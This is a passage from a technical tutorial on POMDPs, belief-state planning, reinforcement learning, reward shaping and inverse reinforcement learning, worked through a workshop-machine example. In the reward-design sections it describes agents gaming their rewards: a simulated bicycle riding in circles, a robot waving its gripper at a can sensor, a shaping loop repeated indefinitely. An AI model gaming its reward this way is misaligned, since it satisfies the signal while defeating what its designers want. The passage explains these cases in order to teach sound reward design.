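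This calculation assumes that, given the machine's condition, an error in one inspection doesn't make an error in another more likely. If a loose wire could cause the same false alarm every morning, a second alarm would add little information to the first. The modeller would then have to include the wire's condition in the state.

### Why the belief is enough

Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) was among the first papers to turn a problem with hidden states into one whose states are beliefs. Spaan also credits Stratonovich and Dynkin with the idea, and Monahan credits Striebel with a proof for a wide class of control problems.

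If two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left, any next action has the same expected reward, Σ b(s) r(s, a), after both. The probability of each observation is also the same, because it depends only on the belief and the action. By the update formula, each observation then leads to the same new belief in both cases, so the same reasoning applies at each remaining step. Every way of continuing therefore has the same value after either history, so the agent loses nothing by remembering only its belief.

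The result is an MDP over beliefs, in which the agent always knows its present state. The agent cannot earn more simply by believing that the machine is sound, although the reward function can make it seem so. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the beliefs come from a correct model, so they match the true frequencies of the states. When the owner's belief in a fault is 0.045, the machine is faulty 4.5% of the time, and the expected reward is the true one.

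### Value as a function of belief

Bellman's equation carries over, with beliefs in place of states:

V_n(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V_{n−1}(b′) ],

where the first sum runs over states, the second runs over observations, and b′ is the belief after a and o. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the agent can't keep a table with a row for each.

For the machine, a formula can replace the table. On the last day, running is worth 10(1 − b) − 20b and idling is worth 0, so

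V₁(b) = max(10 − 30b, 0).

With two days left, running twice is worth 20 − 60b. If the owner inspects and then runs the machine only if no alarm sounds, the total is −1 + 0.9(1 − b) × 10 − 0.1b × 20, or 8 − 11b. Idling twice is worth 0. None of the other 25 policies ever beats all three of these, so

V₂(b) = max(20 − 60b, 8 − 11b, 0).

The owner should run the machine if b is below 0.245, inspect it if b is between 0.245 and 0.727, and leave it idle if b is higher. At b = 0.3 the formula gives 4.7, as before.

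With three days left there are 868 policies, and four of them are enough:

V₃(b) = max(30 − 90b, 17.8 − 25.5b, 17 − 22b, 8).

The owner should now run the machine if b is below 0.189, inspect if b is between 0.189 and 0.409, and repair the machine if b is above 0.409. The two middle terms differ in what the owner does after an alarm. If b was below 0.229, a second inspection is worthwhile, and otherwise the owner idles.

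In 1973 Smallwood and Sondik proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that the optimal value is always a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. A single policy reacts only to observations, so it is worth one amount if the machine starts sound and another if it starts faulty. The belief b only sets the weights in the average of these two amounts, so the policy's value plotted against b is a straight line. The best policy at each belief is the one with the highest line. The optimal value is therefore the upper edge of a finite set of lines, which consists of straight pieces whose slope never decreases from left to right. With three states the lines become planes, and the upper edge is a bowl with flat facets.

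When the process never ends, the discounted value function is still convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces. Sondik adapted Howard's policy iteration to this case in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, approximating with policies whose value functions have finitely many pieces.

### The value of information

Because the value is convex, free information cannot lower it. Suppose the owner has one day left and a neighbour offers to inspect the machine for free. The inspection raises the day's value from 1 to 5.7, because the owner can idle the machine if there is an alarm and run it if there isn't.

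The two possible new beliefs average to the old one, since 0.34 × 0.794 + 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.3. On a convex curve, the average height of two points is never below the height of the curve at their average position. So the owner's expected value after the signal is at least the value without it, however accurate the signal is.

The signal has no value when both new beliefs fall on the same straight piece. With one day left, this happens if b is below 5% or above 82%, the limits at which the best of Wald's decision functions changed.

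The guarantee holds only if the agent maximises expected reward, uses the right probabilities for the signal and works out the best response to it. The signal must also change nothing else, so the guarantee doesn't cover a test that might damage the machine or one whose result would reach a possible buyer. The agent must also have no feelings about the knowledge itself, unlike Faria's Anna, who would rather not look at the price of her parking.

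Better information can hurt an agent that doesn't respond to it well. For example, the foolish policy of inspecting and then running the machine only if the alarm sounds is worth −5.7 when the signal is right 90% of the time and −7 when the signal is perfect. Monahan's survey mentions work by White and Harrington on the conditions under which better observations cannot lower the value of a policy that may not be optimal.

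### The model enters artificial intelligence

By the 1980s, operations researchers had applied POMDPs to maintenance, quality control and auditing. Kaelbling and colleagues introduced this work to artificial intelligence, where planning programs typically produced a sequence of actions, assuming a known starting point and predictable effects.

One example is a robot in an office building that sometimes fails to move when it tries to, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A list of probabilities, one for each possible location, represents this belief exactly, while a single bell curve represents it poorly.

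A smaller example shows how such a list changes. A robot is in one of four squares in a row and can recognise only the third, which is its goal. A command to move east works 90% of the time and otherwise sends the robot west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. At first the other three squares are equally likely. After one move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities of the first, second and fourth squares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The two failures to see the goal make it likely that the robot has been pushing against the eastern wall.

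Most of a robot's actions have a dual effect, changing the state and providing information about it. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes learns that it was in a dead end. A POMDP needs no special rule for probing, because the value of a belief already accounts for how the agent can use it.

Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example is the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

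With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, it should always listen, even if it is certain. Opening a door now would leave it ignorant for the last step, whereas listening lets it open a door with better information at the end. Over an unlimited future with discounting, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. An agent can follow this rule with a small counter instead of a belief. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five.

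Such compact policies are hard to find. The witness algorithm, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe, builds the set of useful policies one policy at a time. It searches for a belief at which some new policy would do better than every policy found so far, adds the best policy for that belief, and stops when no such belief exists. In experiments, it became impractical above about 15 states and 15 observations.

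Exact methods are difficult to use because they must consider so many candidate policies. To plan one step further, an exact method must combine each action with every way of assigning a useful shorter policy to each observation. With four actions, 15 observations and only three useful shorter policies, there are 4 × 3¹⁵ candidates, or about 57 million. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

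### How hard the problem is

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared the model with and without hidden states. Algorithms can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With hidden states and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the agent receives no observations and needs only a fixed plan, the problem is NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier but still not solvable in polynomial time.

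With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy has a value above a given threshold, even when rewards are discounted. Discounting does make approximation possible. Rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so solving a long enough finite problem gives a value as close to the best as desired. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable in general.

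Assuming that PSPACE is larger than the class of polynomial-time problems, these results rule out a fast, exact method that works on every POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that even with unlimited calculation in advance, an agent probably could not follow an optimal policy efficiently. But these are worst-case results, so they don't imply that the workshop's problem is hard or rule out good approximate policies for the problems engineers have.

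Limiting the agent to simple policies still leaves a hard problem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Roboticists could not avoid this difficulty by choosing another model. Kurniawati points out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* that moving even a single point through three dimensions with uncertain control and location is PSPACE-hard.

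### Solving by sampling

Most possible beliefs about a large system will never arise. A robot that starts near the front door will not believe that it is equally likely to be in any of a thousand rooms. Point-based solvers therefore sample beliefs and keep one useful policy for each. An early point-based solver, which Kurniawati describes as a breakthrough, found good policies for a problem with 870 states, when most test problems had fewer than 30.

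Online solvers go further and plan only from the agent's present belief. Most of them repeat these steps:

1. Draw a possible state at random from the belief.
2. Choose an action, and let a simulator supply the next state, an observation and a reward. Continue for several steps, choosing each action from the simulated observations and not from the simulated state.
3. Store the results in a tree that branches at every action and every observation, with a rough estimate of the value beyond the last step.
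4. Work back up the tree, updating the value of each action. Later simulations try the promising actions more often.
5. When time runs out, take the best first action, receive a real observation, update the belief and start again.

Suppose the workshop's owner simulates 1,000 inspections. On average, 300 machines are faulty, and the alarm goes off for 270 of these and for 70 of the machines without faults. The alarm stays silent for the other 660, of which 30 are faulty, and running all 660 would earn an average of 8.64 per machine. The simulation gives the correct value of running a machine after silence without using Bayes' rule, because the branches of the tree sort the states by the observations they produce.

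The number of simulations needed for an accurate average depends on how much the returns vary, not directly on the number of states, so sampling avoids much of the curse of dimensionality. The tree still grows with each further step, because every action and observation adds branches.

The belief update in step 5 can also use samples. A particle filter stores thousands of possible states, moves each one forward with the simulator, gives more weight to those that make the real observation likely, and draws a new set according to the weights.

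In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) redesigned these steps for graphics processors, which can run tens of thousands of simulations at once. Most solvers repeatedly search for the best action at each point in the tree, so parallel simulations must keep waiting for one another's results. Their solver, VOPP, instead subtracts a penalty when the agent departs from a reference policy. With that penalty, a formula gives the value of each belief directly, and the simulations only have to estimate averages. VOPP then updates the reference policy and repeats, gradually moving it towards the best policy for the original problem.

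VOPP was tested on a laptop against three earlier solvers. In the navigation task, a robot crosses a partly unknown map with 169 × 2¹²⁴ possible states, or about 4 × 10³⁹. In the other task, two agents with noisy sensors choose among 625 joint actions to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. The table gives average discounted rewards over 200 trials, by planning time per step.

| Solver | Navigation, 0.05 s | Navigation, 1 s | Rocks, 0.05 s | Rocks, 1 s |
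|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 10.7 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 5.2 | 9.3 | 19.2 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 0.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −2.0 | −0.5 | −9.7 | 6.7 |

VOPP did better in a twentieth of a second than any of the others did in a full second. It reached the goal in 94% of the navigation trials, against 77% for HyP-DESPOT. Some of the advantage comes from hardware, since DESPOT and POMCP ran only on the laptop's main processor. The scores also don't measure how far VOPP is from the best possible policy, which no exact method could compute for problems of this size. In a larger rock-collecting task with 3,025 actions, VOPP collected 84% of the good rocks, but the other programs crashed, so there is no comparison.

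Hoerger and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a hall with 300 people, each either shy or curious. The robot sees where people are but has to infer their characters from how they move. When everyone was shy, it learned to head straight for people and let them step aside, and it needed 77 steps on average. When everyone was curious, people gathered round the robot, so it yelled about 12 times to make them back away and took 124 steps.

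*Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most online planners do poorly when they must look more than about 15 steps ahead. Its solver uses a very fast motion planner, which ignores uncertainty, to propose whole sequences of movements, then combines these sequences and evaluates them against the robot's belief. It handled tasks with up to 3,000 steps of lookahead and states described by up to 35 numbers, and succeeded more often than the solvers it was compared with, in some tasks several times as often. Because each sequence is a short fixed plan, the solver can look further ahead but has fewer chances to react. It also keeps the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so its solution can differ from the best policy for the original problem.

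*Vec-QMDP* (2026) plans for self-driving cars on ordinary processors. It notes that graphics processors lose efficiency when parallel simulations take different branches of a program, which often happens when other road users react.

### When the model is wrong

The belief update and the solvers all assume the agent's model is correct. If it isn't, the agent can follow every step properly and still reach inaccurate beliefs.

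If an agent in the tiger problem thinks its hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 65% accurate, it opens a door once it has a lead of two, believing the risk of meeting the tiger is 3% when it is 22%. It expects to gain 6.7 on average from opening the door, but loses 14.7 on average. If it thinks its hearing is 65% accurate when it is really 85% accurate, it waits for a lead of five when two would do. It then listens about seven times instead of fewer than three, but opens the wrong door only about once in 5,800 attempts.

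*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in simulations. Agents that overrated their sensors observed too little and succeeded less often, while agents that underrated them observed too much but stayed safe. The paper recommends an objective that rewards information for its own sake, because the extra observations partly make up for overconfidence. This helps when acting too early is the more serious mistake, but an agent that already underrates its sensors would waste even more time observing.

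Underrating a sensor can also stop an agent from observing at all. If the inspection is right with probability q, the workshop's two-day inspection policy is worth 13q − 7. An owner who thinks q is 0.6 expects 0.8 from it and prefers to run the machine twice for 2. If q is actually 0.9, the inspection policy is worth 4.7, which is 2.7 more than running the machine twice, but an owner who never inspects won't collect the evidence needed to correct the estimate.

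The same formula shows how large an error in q can be before the policy should change. Inspecting is better than running twice as long as q is above about 0.69, so an owner who thinks q is 0.9 can overestimate it by about 21 percentage points and still be right to inspect. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) generalizes this with a method for finding the largest error in the observation probabilities that still keeps a policy's value above a chosen threshold.

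In the workshop, small errors cause small losses, because the value of each policy changes smoothly with the probabilities. In systems with continuous states, whether small errors cause small losses depends on how the error is measured, as Kara and Yüksel (2018) showed in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*. Under mild conditions, if the assumed prior and the true one give almost the same probability to every event, the best achievable cost is almost the same too. But a prior built from data may never be close in this sense. For example, a prior built from a thousand measured temperatures gives probability 1 to those exact values, while a continuous distribution gives them probability 0. With more data, such a prior gives more accurate averages of smooth quantities, but Kara and Yüksel found that this weaker kind of closeness guarantees good control only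 with further assumptions about the sensors.

*Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) gives both positive and negative results for errors in the transition probabilities. A later review, *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), summarises the conditions for robustness. Policies designed with a model may not approach the best performance even if the model becomes accurate at each separate state and action. The accuracy must also hold as the state and action vary.

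*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) considers an agent that knows how accurate its sensors are but has only estimated the transition probabilities. Under the paper's assumptions, the effect of each past error on the belief shrinks geometrically, so recent errors matter most. Errors about a sensor's accuracy, however, can build up. If the owner thinks inspections are right 90% of the time when they are right only 60% of the time, two alarms raise the owner's probability of a fault from 0.3 to 0.97 instead of 0.49.

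An agent that is unsure of its model can include that uncertainty in the state. The owner's states would then be "sound with a good sensor", "sound with a poor sensor", "faulty with a good sensor" and "faulty with a poor sensor", and the belief would give a probability to each. Feldbaum's dual control has this structure, since an unknown effect of the controls is a hidden state that never changes. Adding states makes the problem larger, and it helps only with errors that the modeller has thought of. If the model leaves out the possibility that someone has disconnected the alarm, no observation can make the owner consider it. Three silent mornings will then lower the owner's probability of a fault from 30% to 0.06%, even if the alarm is disconnected and the probability should still be 30% because the silence gives no information.

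## Reward as a signal to a learning agent, 1980s to 2004

Every method so far gives the agent the transition probabilities and the reward function, or at least a prior over them. An agent may be able to do without such a model if it is unreliable. In the 1980s, reinforcement learning researchers began to build agents that start with neither the probabilities nor the reward function and learn what their actions do by trying them.

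In Bellman's equation, r(s, a) is part of the analyst's model, so the workshop's owner could use it to pick a policy before the first morning and didn't need to see any earnings until the end. An agent that doesn't know this formula can learn what its actions are worth only if it receives a reward after each one, so the reward becomes a signal to learn from as well as the criterion for choosing a policy.

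### Where the agent ends

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), describes an interface between agent and environment with three signals. At time t, the agent receives the state S_t from the environment and chooses an action A_t to send back. One step later, the environment returns a reward R_{t+1} and the next state S_{t+1}.

They draw the boundary so that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, as are a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. For example, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

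The reward calculation is always outside the agent, even if it happens inside the same machine and the agent knows the formula. Sutton and Barto explain that this is because the reward defines the task. If the agent could set its own reward, it could complete any task by awarding itself the maximum.

This is a rule for drawing up the model, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the hardware. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever a sensor registers a can in its bin, and it learns to earn points by waving its gripper in front of the sensor. The robot has not crossed the boundary, because it has only used an ordinary action to change what the environment sends back.

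### One step of learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of the best-known methods for such agents, in 1989. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After it takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, it changes one of these numbers:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

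where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

Suppose a program runs the workshop. It observes the machine's condition every morning but starts with no information about the four actions it can take, so all eight estimates start at 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The machine is faulty, and the program repairs it. The program receives a reward of −12 and observes that the machine is sound. Its estimates for a sound machine are still 0, so the target for the update is −12 + 0.9 × 0 = −12, and Q(faulty, repair) moves halfway from 0 to −12, to −6.

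The program then runs the sound machine for ten days and earns 10 each day. Its estimate for running a sound machine rises to 5, 9.75, 14.3 and so on, reaching 40 on the tenth day. Next, the program repairs another faulty machine. The reward is −12 again, but a sound machine now seems to be worth 40, so the new estimate is −12 + 0.9 × 40 = 24. That is 30 more than the old estimate, so Q(faulty, repair) rises by half of that, from −6 to 9.

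If the program keeps trying every action in both conditions, this estimate approaches 78, the value that policy iteration computed from the full model. The program never estimates a transition probability. As Sutton and Barto point out, an agent with correct Q-values can pick the best action without a model of the environment.

The second repair was a lucky choice, however. After the first repair, the estimate was −6 for repairing and 0 for idling. A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would have left the second machine idle and never learned that repairing was the better action. Learners therefore need to take some actions that look worse, often by choosing at random on a small fraction of steps. This is a crude kind of probing, because an agent without a model can't predict what an experiment might reveal.

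Learning from experience also concentrates effort on the states the agent encounters. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, far too many for value iteration. The program TD-Gammon learned to play with exceptional skill, although Sutton and Barto think it may choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, because those positions never arise in games against experts.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed that this signal is enough to express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, quotes his original wording, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), credits the hypothesis to the computer scientist Michael Littman as well as to Sutton.

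Several of these words exclude preferences described earlier. "Expected value" excludes the preference of the owner who left the machine idle because they wanted 90% assurance. "Cumulative sum" excludes that of the owner who needed at least 15 by the end of the week, unless the state includes the money earned so far. "Scalar" means that every trade-off, such as between a robot's speed and its safety, must be reduced to a single number.

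The phrase "well thought of" is less precise than the terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the reward hypothesis was hard to prove or refute until Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when it holds. Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis with examples. A robot learning to walk can receive a reward in proportion to its forward motion, a robot in a maze can receive −1 for every step until it escapes, and a chess program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. These examples are good evidence that rewards are flexible, but they can't establish a claim about all goals.

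### What the designer wants and what the designer writes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive an agent's utilities from its own preferences, so the two always match. In reinforcement learning, someone else usually supplies the reward function. Abel and colleagues separate the two roles by imagining a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice writes a reward function to convey what she wants Bob to do, and Bob learns from the rewards. The function may not match her preferences, and Bob's behaviour may not match either one.

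In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on their attempts to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function rewarded this behaviour, since the program collected rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

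The program had learned what the function rewarded, but the function didn't match the designers' preferences, so more training would not have helped. By contrast, the workshop program that stops repairing after one disappointing attempt is rewarded with exactly the profits the owner cares about, but it hasn't explored enough to learn the best behaviour. More training with more exploration would help.

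Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. But rewarding only the final result can go wrong too. In one of their exercises, a robot receives 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The designer wanted a quick escape, but the robot shows no improvement because an escape after a thousand steps earns as much as one after ten.

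Even a correct reward for the final result can be hard to learn from, because the agent may act for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers may therefore add bonuses for progress, as Randløv and Alstrøm did. To do this safely, designers need to know which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged.

### Scaling and constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. If the workshop's owner counts profits in cents instead of dollars, the return of every policy is 100 times as large. Multiplying by zero would make all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

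Adding a constant c to every reward is safe if all policies last equally long. When the process never ends and the discount factor is below 1, every policy gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of a sound machine from 100 to 150 and that of a faulty one from 78 to 128, so the best actions stay the same. Without discounting, adding a constant c to every reward over a fixed number of periods N raises the value of every policy by Nc.

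Adding a constant to every reward does matter when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, leaving in 10 steps earns −10 and leaving in 50 steps earns −50, so the agent should leave as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to every reward, the totals become 10 and 50, and the best policy is never to leave. This problem doesn't arise for von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent, because its utilities apply to complete outcomes, so the constant is added once per outcome rather than once per step.

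### Shaping

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes shaping as giving a learner extra rewards that encourage progress. Klassen uses a small version of the bicycle problem to show how it can fail. The bicycle moves along a short track, and each move earns −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100, with no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to moves in the right direction. Moving one place forward and then back used to earn −1 − 1 = −2, but now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. The bicycle can repeat this loop indefinitely, so it has no reason to go to the goal.

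The designer can close the loop by subtracting 3 for every move back. Forward and back then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, as it did originally. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. On the track, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive places. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal.

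The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, they add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on are each added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the policies keep their order. Without discounting, the argument requires every episode to end in a state with potential 0.

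The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that moves from a potential of 0 to a potential of 10 and back receives 10, then −10 one step later, which is discounted to −9, so it gains 1 on each loop. With the correct formula, it receives 0.9 × 10 = 9 and then −10, which is again discounted to −9, so it gains nothing.

A good potential can make a problem very easy. In the workshop with a discount factor of 0.9, let the potentials be the true values, 100 for a sound machine and 78 for a faulty one. A repair then has a shaped reward of −12 + 0.9 × 100 − 78 = 0. The same calculation for every action gives these rewards:

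| Action | Sound, original | Sound, shaped | Faulty, original | Faulty, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 0 | −20 | −27.8 |
| Idle | 0 | −10 | 0 | −7.8 |
| Inspect | −1 | −11 | −1 | −8.8 |
| Repair | −12 | −22 | −12 | 0 |

With the original rewards, repairing brings less reward that day but more later. With the shaped rewards, the best long-run action in each condition also brings the most reward that day, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would always choose correctly. A designer who knew the true values would not need a learner, but a rough guess at them can also serve as a potential. For a grid in which each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

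Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner can get the same effect as shaping without any bonus. If it adds Φ(s) to its initial estimate for every action in state s, the same experiences change its estimates by the same amounts as they would under shaping. It also behaves the same way, provided it chooses actions by the differences between their estimates, as nearly all learners do. Shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the initial estimates, which are one of the places where Sutton and Barto recommend putting advice about how to achieve a goal.

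The equivalence also explains why a bonus may not speed up learning, even when the theorem guarantees that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to reach a goal once. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high reduce this to polynomial time.

The mathematics predates its use in reinforcement learning. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

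### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A designer who can't write down a good reward function may still be able to show an agent what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Kalman had posed this problem for linear controllers in 1964, and Ng and Russell (2000) posed it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for artificial agents. The observer could copy the behaviour instead, but Ng and Russell thought that a reward function was often a much shorter description of it.

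Too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but the choice is a convention, because the behaviour does not show that the agent's actual rewards differed that much between policies.

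Later work made the problem more tractable by assuming that the agent isn't perfectly consistent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. A parameter λ controls how random it is. If all rewards were zero, this agent would take all its actions equally often, so zero reward no longer fits every behavior. The frequencies of its actions also show how much better one action is than another.

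Even so, the observer can't recover the reward. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces this behaviour and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The behaviour determines the first term. The other two terms have the form of Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping bonus, with −v as the potential, and the observer can choose v freely. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The workshop has two conditions and four actions, so there are eight rewards to find. The four probabilities in each condition add up to 1, so the observer learns only six independent numbers, two fewer than needed. The observer must also know λ, because doubling both λ and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged.

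The missing numbers matter as soon as something changes. An owner with the original rewards in the table above would run the workshop exactly as an owner with the shaped ones would, so the observer can't tell whether the owner repairs a faulty machine for the sake of later profits or because repairing is pleasant compared with the alternatives. Suppose the spare parts are defective and repairs stop working. An owner with the original rewards stops repairing, because each repair costs 12 and achieves nothing, but an owner with the shaped rewards goes on repairing for ever, because that earns 0 a day and idling earns −7.8. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in people's past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do under a new government policy.

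The same change can help the observer infer the rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that if an agent keeps the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, its behaviour in both determines the rewards up to a constant. Observing the agent under two different discount factors in one environment is also enough. For example, an owner who cared only about today would leave a faulty machine idle under the original rewards but repair it under the shaped ones, so the owner's behaviour would show which rewards applied.

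*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the shaping ambiguity remains however rich the data from a single environment are, unless the observer restricts the form of the reward or fixes the potential by convention. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to systems with infinitely many states and actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed data from watching what people do and from asking them to compare whole courses of events. They found that with both kinds of data, several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are unlimited.

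All these results assume that the observer sees the same state as the agent and knows which actions are open to it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the observer's model omits part of the state, the inferred reward can partly reflect the agent's beliefs or constraints. For example, an owner may leave a faulty machine alone because they can't see the fault or can't get spare parts. An observer who knows about the fault but not the owner's reason will infer that the owner dislikes repairs. A program trained on that inferred reward may leave machines broken even when it can see the fault and has the parts.

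## Histories in place of states, from 2000

An observer whose model leaves out part of the state can misread an agent's rewards, and an agent with such a model can misread its system. One way to avoid this mistake is to list no states and model only the history of actions and observations that pass between the agent and the system.

### The loop without states

An agent is now a function π that gives each action a probability π(a | h) after any history h. A system is a function ρ that gives each observation a probability ρ(o | h, a) after any history and next action. If h₀ is the empty history and h_t is the history after t steps, the two functions together give the history a₁o₁…a_n o_n the probability

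π(a₁ | h₀) ρ(o₁ | h₀, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) ρ(o₂ | h₁, a₂) × … × π(a_n | h_{n−1}) ρ(o_n | h_{n−1}, a_n).

In the workshop, ρ gives the alarm a probability of 0.34 at the first inspection. At the second inspection, the probability is 0.74 if the alarm sounded the first time and 0.14 if it didn't. Someone who had these numbers, and the corresponding ones for longer histories, could give the probability of an alarm at every inspection without knowing that faults exist. A loose wire that caused the same false alarm every morning would change the numbers, but the modeller wouldn't have to add a state for it.

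Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, describe an agent that uses the web through a computer. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, and its observations are the pixels on the screen. Nobody could list the states of the web, but the keys and pixels are easy to list. In their model the reward is a function of the history, the action and the next observation, so it can depend only on what the agent observes. The workshop's profits can serve as the reward if the final count of the earnings is one of the observations.

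The drawback of this generality is that an agent never meets the same history twice, because each history is longer than the one before. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, remind readers that they can never return to the state they were in before reading that sentence. An agent that treated every history separately would learn nothing from experience, so agents need some assumption about which histories resemble each other.

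### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined decision theory with a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had devised in the 1960s. The resulting agent, now called AIXI, assumes that its observations and rewards come from some computer program, and that shorter programs are more likely. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step k of a lifetime of m steps in a single line:

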